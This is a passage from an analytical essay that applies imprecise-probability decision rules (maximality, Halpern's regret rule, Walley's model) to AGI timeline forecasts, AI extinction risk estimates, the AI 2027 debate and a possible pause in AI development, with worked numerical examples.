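| 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.8 | Don't invest |

Expected value is the same in every row, so someone who maximises it never invests. The regret rule favours investing only when the measures differ greatly. In the second row, it no longer favours investing if the weight on the more pessimistic measure falls below 0.75.

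### A range for AGI by 2036

Walley's imprecise Beta model gives a range directly from the record of failures. With one trial a year, there were 64 failures by the end of 2020, and there are 16 more trials by the end of 2036. The upper probability comes from priors whose mean approaches 1. At a prior strength of s = 1, the probability that all 16 trials fail is then:

64/65 × 65/66 × … × 79/80 = 64/80

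The upper probability of AGI by 2036 is therefore 20%. At s = 2 it is 36%. The lower probability is zero in both cases, as it always is in this model before the first success.

The length of a trial makes no difference at s = 1. Monthly trials give 768/960, which is also 0.8. But the start date matters a great deal. If the forecaster starts counting in 2000, they have only 20 failures by the end of 2020, and the upper probability is 16/36, or 44%.

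Davidson's first-trial probabilities, from 1/1000 to 1/100, give a much narrower range of 1.5% to 9%, because he used reference classes to exclude other values. The range is only as reliable as his judgments about which values to exclude. Including his own alternative assumptions would widen it. He calculates a 28% chance of AGI by 2036 when he defines trials in terms of computation, uses a high first-trial probability and starts counting failures late. He also gives some weight to the hypothesis that AGI is impossible, and including that hypothesis in the set would reduce the lower bound to zero.

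How much these differences matter depends on the stakes. Suppose that preparing for AGI loses 1 unit if AGI doesn't arrive by 2036, and that failing to prepare loses R units if it does. In Davidson's example, R is 2. Under a distribution that gives AGI probability p, preparing is better when pR > 1 − p, or equivalently when R > (1 − p)/p. Maximality settles the choice only when the same option is better under every distribution in the set.

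| Forecast | AGI by 2036 | Don't prepare if R is below | Prepare if R is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability of 1/300 | 4.2% | 23 | 23 |
| First-trial probabilities from 1/1000 to 1/100 | 1.5% to 8.9% | 10 | 66 |
| Walley's model, s = 1 | 0 to 20% | 4 | No value |
| Walley's model, s = 2 | 0 to 36% | 1.8 | No value |

With Davidson's range, maximality permits either choice when R is between 10 and 66. Someone who thinks that being unprepared would be a thousand times as bad as preparing for nothing should prepare under every prior in the range, so she doesn't need to decide between 1/1000 and 1/100. With Walley's model, maximality never requires her to prepare, however large R is, because the lower probability is zero.

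If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, there are 70 failures and ten years left. The range from Davidson's first-trial probabilities is then 0.9% to 5.6%, and the ranges from Walley's model are 0 to 12.5% at s = 1 and 0 to 23% at s = 2. All are well below Metaculus's forecast of 50% by 2033, mainly because they leave out everything AI can already do. If every distribution in a set leaves out the same evidence, even a wide range can be entirely too low or too high.

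### Halpern's rule applied to Davidson's priors

Davidson didn't apply the regret rule to his priors, but the calculation is short. The probability of 64 failures in a row is 94% under the prior with a first-trial probability of 1/1000, 82% with 1/300 and 61% with 1/100. If the three priors start with equal weights, dividing each probability by the largest gives new weights of 1, 0.88 and 0.65.

The largest weighted regret from preparing is about 0.985, under the 1/1000 prior. The largest from not preparing is 0.65 × 0.089 × R, or about 0.058R, under the 1/100 prior. The forecaster therefore prepares if R is above about 17. If she instead uses the same weights to average the three priors, she gets a 4.3% chance of AGI by 2036 and prepares if R is above about 22. Halpern's rule and Davidson's method give different answers only when R is between about 17 and 22, a narrow range compared with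 the uncertainty about R.

The regret rule has a clear advantage over maximality when the set contains extreme priors. If the forecaster adds the hypothesis that AGI is impossible, maximality can never require her to prepare, whereas the regret rule's threshold rises only from 17 to about 18. The threshold is also about 18 if she includes every first-trial probability between 0 and 1, so she doesn't have to choose one. High first-trial probabilities made 64 failures very unlikely, so they have lost most of their weight, and very low ones add little regret from not preparing.

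She still has to choose the shape of the priors. The threshold of 18 comes from assuming one virtual success, as Davidson usually does. With the priors in Walley's model at s = 1, the same rule gives a threshold of about 60. Halpern's rule removes the choice that mattered most in Davidson's model, but the shape of the priors can still change the threshold by a factor of more than three.

### Unknown unknowns

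Halpern also doubted that the model covered everything important, particularly changes over time. If AGI requires three breakthroughs, each one changes the chance of success afterwards. A government hostile to AI research could come to power, or a country could attack a rival that seemed close to AGI. Halpern suspected that ten smart people would think of many more possibilities, and wanted the model to allow explicitly for "unknown unknowns". Davidson accepted that the report had probably missed some possibilities, and said readers should treat its results as one perspective on the question.

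A forecaster can allow for cases the model misses by trusting it only partly. Suppose she gives 90% of her credence to Davidson's central prior, which puts the probability of AGI by 2036 at 4.2%, and leaves the probability unspecified for the other 10%. If AGI certainly won't arrive by 2036 in the cases the model misses, its overall probability is 0.9 × 4.2%, or 3.8%. If it certainly will, the overall probability is 13.8%, so her range is 3.8% to 13.8%.

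Someone who uses a single distribution has to fill in the missing 10%. If she gives AGI an even chance of arriving by 2036 in those cases, her forecast is 8.8%. That is more than twice the model's forecast, and over half of it comes from a guess about factors she hasn't thought of. Using the range avoids that guess, but the range still depends on the 10%, which she can't get from the model. If the model has missed the most important factors, 10% is too low and the range is too narrow.

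### Whether such numbers should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a more basic objection to forecasts of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, which is harder to estimate than the arrival date of AGI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a theory, or a good track record.

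They think all three fail here. People have suggested animal extinctions, industrial accidents and the industrial revolution as reference classes, but none of these is much evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Theory works for asteroids, because physicists can use thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large ones happen, but nobody has a similar theory of technological progress and government.

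Their argument about track records uses two imaginary forecasters. Both always know the true probability of an event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%, and so greatly exaggerates the rarest risks. If they forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts for the better one to be identified with confidence by the logarithmic score, or about a trillion by the Brier score.

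These numbers are so large partly because the two people forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, their scores would differ only when the true probability is below 1%. About 100,000 forecasts would be enough under the logarithmic score, or about 1,000 if researchers counted only events with probabilities below 1%. A track record could therefore expose this kind of exaggeration. The main obstacle is the reference class problem, because there aren't a thousand events that resemble extinction from AI.

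Narayanan and Kapoor also point to how much the forecasts vary. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12%, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less.

Earlier in 2024, the blogger Scott Alexander defended probabilities for this sort of event in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He compares a fair coin, a coin with an unknown bias, and an unknown process with outcomes arbitrarily labelled "heads" and "tails". The probability of heads is 50% for all three, although we know very different amounts about them. In his view, a probability describes the balance between the outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence is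 behind it can ask. This is close to Keynes's distinction between balance and weight.

Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI less firmly than probabilities about elections or Mars landings. But he thinks a number is still clearer than "fairly unlikely", because a space agency might act very differently on a 5% chance and a 25% chance. He also argues that someone with no knowledge should give AI a 50% chance of destroying the world, and that people who find this absurd must know something relevant, such as that most technologies haven't destroyed it. He seems right that those people know something relevant, but the 50% figure has the usual problem with indifference, since someone who divided the future into three outcomes instead of two would start at a third.

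Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander that giving probabilities to unique events isn't wrong in principle, but they object to governments using these particular probabilities to justify policies. In their view, a government that restricts people, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and a forecaster's estimate of 3% isn't one. Alexander's advice to ask the forecaster for the evidence doesn't meet this objection, because Narayanan and Kapoor think there is hardly any evidence to give.

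*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that probabilities make people accountable, because others can track who forecasts AI progress accurately, and that they work well alongside scenario planning. The accountability argument is good for forecasts of measurable milestones, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support, but it is weaker for forecasts of extinction, because nobody could score them if it happened.

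Replacing the number with a range wouldn't satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, because a range of 0.38% to 3% has no better reference class than either endpoint. But their advice to governments resembles a decision rule for sets of probabilities. They recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. Suppose a measure costs 1 unit and would remove the whole risk. The measure is worthwhile if extinction is more than about 33 times as bad as that cost at a probability of 3%, or more than about 263 times as bad at 0.38%. If the measure must also be worthwhile when the risk is negligible, it needs some other benefit, however bad extinction would be.

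This is much stricter than maximality. Narayanan and Kapoor defend the strictness by placing the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That political principle is reasonable for bans but less convincing for spending on safety research, which restricts nobody. They also say that limiting AI development would probably increase the risk, but this is another judgment about an unprecedented event, so the same doubts apply.

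### A pause in AI development

Sometimes it is unclear even whether a policy would help or harm. A pause in AI development might reduce the risk of extinction by giving safety researchers more time, or increase it by letting less careful developers catch up. Suppose a forecaster's probability that a pause would reduce the risk ranges from 0.45 to 0.65, and the possible benefit and harm are equally large. Pausing then has a higher expected value than not pausing under some of her distributions and a lower one under others, so maximality permits either choice.

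A little more evidence won't change this. Suppose one of her reasons for favouring a pause is an open letter with nearly 34,000 signatures, and the number then rises to 40,000. If this news is 1.1 times as likely in the case where a pause would help as in the case where it wouldn't, her range moves to about 0.47 to 0.67, which still includes 0.5. The news would have to be at least 1.22 times as likely to raise the whole range to at least 0.5. If she had started with a precise credence of 0.5, any evidence in favour of a pause, however weak, would have raised it above 0.5.

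If she decides by using a midpoint, her decision can depend on where she takes it. Suppose a pause helps only if developers use the time well, which has a probability of 0.4 to 0.9, and rival countries don't race ahead, which has a probability of 0.5 to 1. If the two are independent, the probability that both happen ranges from 0.2 to 0.9, and its midpoint is 0.55, so she would support the pause. If she instead multiplies the midpoints of the two inputs, she gets 0.65 × 0.75, or about 0.49, and would oppose it.

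In this example, even informative research can fail to settle the decision. If she investigates the developers and concludes that the probability that they would use the time well is exactly 0.9, her range for a pause helping becomes 0.45 to 0.9. Maximality still permits both options because she doesn't know enough about the rival countries.

A government must still decide whether to pause AI development. Like the donor choosing between two charities, it can follow a best guess or choose on other grounds, such as how fairly the costs would fall. AI pauses have no track record to show whether a best guess would be better than chance.

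### The argument over AI 2027

A similar dispute followed *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI companies automate their own research within a few years. It came with a mathematical model of when AI would write software better than the best human programmers. An outside critic argued that the model's structure had little empirical support. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, accepted some of the critic's corrections and paid him or her $500. But they maintained that AI this capable was a serious possibility by 2027, and that a flawed model was better than none because others could criticise and improve it.

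The model's forecast depended heavily on whether the length of the tasks that AI can do would grow faster than exponentially even before AI sped up its own development. Lifland had given this a 45% chance. In an updated version of the model, the median dates for superhuman programmers were 2029 and 2030, but the chance of having them by the end of 2027 was still roughly 25% to 40%. Lifland said this chance would be significantly lower without the assumption of faster growth, though still above 10%.

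A defender of imprecise credences asked why a forecaster should turn such intuitions into exact numbers. If the forecaster is choosing the median for an input and can't say why it should be 40 rather than 50, she should include both. She can still leave out values she has reason to reject. For example, someone who has followed recent progress in AI might reasonably exclude 2060 as a median date for AGI without being able to choose between 2030 and 2033.

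One of the scenario's authors agreed that nobody could determine the inputs precisely, but thought the model was still valuable as a framework that let readers inspect the reasoning behind it. That is a good reason to build the model, but it doesn't explain why the results should be exact. A modeller could publish the same framework with a range for each disputed input.

Another participant objected that a range wide enough to include every plausible opinion would run from almost 0 to almost 1, leaving people unable to act. In the calculations for 2036, the range of 1.5% to 9% settles the choice for most large stakes, but a range that starts at zero never favours preparing. So ranges can guide decisions, but only if the forecaster can justify leaving some opinions out.

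### How recent forecasts handle doubts about the model

Since then, forecasters have become more open about the difference between what a model implies and what they believe. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists model outputs separately from "all-things-considered" forecasts, which adjust for what the models leave out. In April 2025, two versions of the model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for superhuman programmers, but Lifland's own median was 2030, partly because the model might be badly designed or missing something.

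The project has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), each forecaster weighted three ways of estimating the date, and the model combined them into one forecast. This is Davidson's method, so Halpern's objection applies here too.

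The same update makes its forecasts conditional on AI companies going as fast as technically feasible. This condition excludes some of the events Halpern worried about, such as government opposition to AI research. It makes the forecasts clearer, but readers who want to know when AGI will actually arrive must add their own estimate of how likely such delays are.

The measurements behind these forecasts also depend on modelling choices. METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete are among the most widely used evidence about timelines. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the estimates have become more sensitive to such choices as AI masters more of the test tasks. Correcting one mistake in the analysis reduced the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, but changed the estimates for earlier models less. An error like this therefore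 distorts the apparent trend as well as the latest figure, which affects every forecast based on the trend.

Alexander's own forecasts, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, allow for model error within a single distribution instead of using a set of probabilities. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Part of the remaining 25% is for the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything". This is one way to account for unknown unknowns, but it assumes that being wrong would mostly mean a later date. An unforeseen breakthrough could also bring AGI sooner.

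### One broad distribution

If experts keep disagreeing about when transformative AI will arrive, a forecaster can respond by spreading her credence over a wide range of dates. On this view, she should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. One such distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80% chance that transformative AI will take between 3 and 100 years.

Even people known for expecting advanced AI soon have broad probability distributions over when it will arrive. Kokotajlo's 2026 forecast for AI that matches top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks had a median of 2030, but its 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. The forecast implied a 28% chance during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. The median alone doesn't show this spread. A planner who used the whole distribution would prepare for several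 of these periods instead of just the most likely one.

A broad distribution therefore offers much of what people want from a set of probabilities, because it prevents false confidence about the date and encourages people to hedge. But its probabilities are still precise. The broad distribution above gives transformative AI exactly a 20% chance of arriving within five years. If one expert gives 5% and another gives 35%, their average is also 20%, the same as if both had said 20%. The experts' disagreement can immediately change the decision of someone who uses the regret rule, as it did in the table of five measures, but it doesn't matter to someone who maximises expected value until new evidence arrives.

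Some of the spread may also come from unclear definitions. "Transformative" could mean AI that could take over the world, AI that leaves half of all people permanently unemployable, or AI that doubles the rate of technological progress, and these might arrive years apart. The forecaster needs a separate forecast for each definition, because neither a broader distribution nor a set of probabilities removes the ambiguity.

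*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that forecast dates have moved earlier and that the gap between optimistic and pessimistic forecasts has narrowed. Someone who builds a set of probabilities from expert opinion might narrow it too. Narrowing it would be justified if the experts had reached similar views independently, but much less so if they had all relied on the same few measurements, such as METR's. The review warns that disagreement may last until events settle it, and recommends investments that are useful across many scenarios.

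Many plans are more useful in some scenarios than in others. Suppose an author can write a book about AI policy that will take five years to have an effect, or do a quicker project that is worth 60% as much. The book is worthless if transformative AI arrives first. If the chance of that is 20%, the book's expected value is 80% of its full value, so it is the better choice. But some forecasters give a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years. If the author treats that as the deadline, the book's expected value falls to 50%, and the quicker project is better.

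With a range of 20% to 50%, maximality permits either project. Averaging the two forecasts gives 35%, which favours the book. The regret rule with equal weights also favours the book, but very narrowly. If the quicker project were worth only 30% as much as the book, the book would be better at both ends of the range, and the author could start writing without deciding which forecast to believe.
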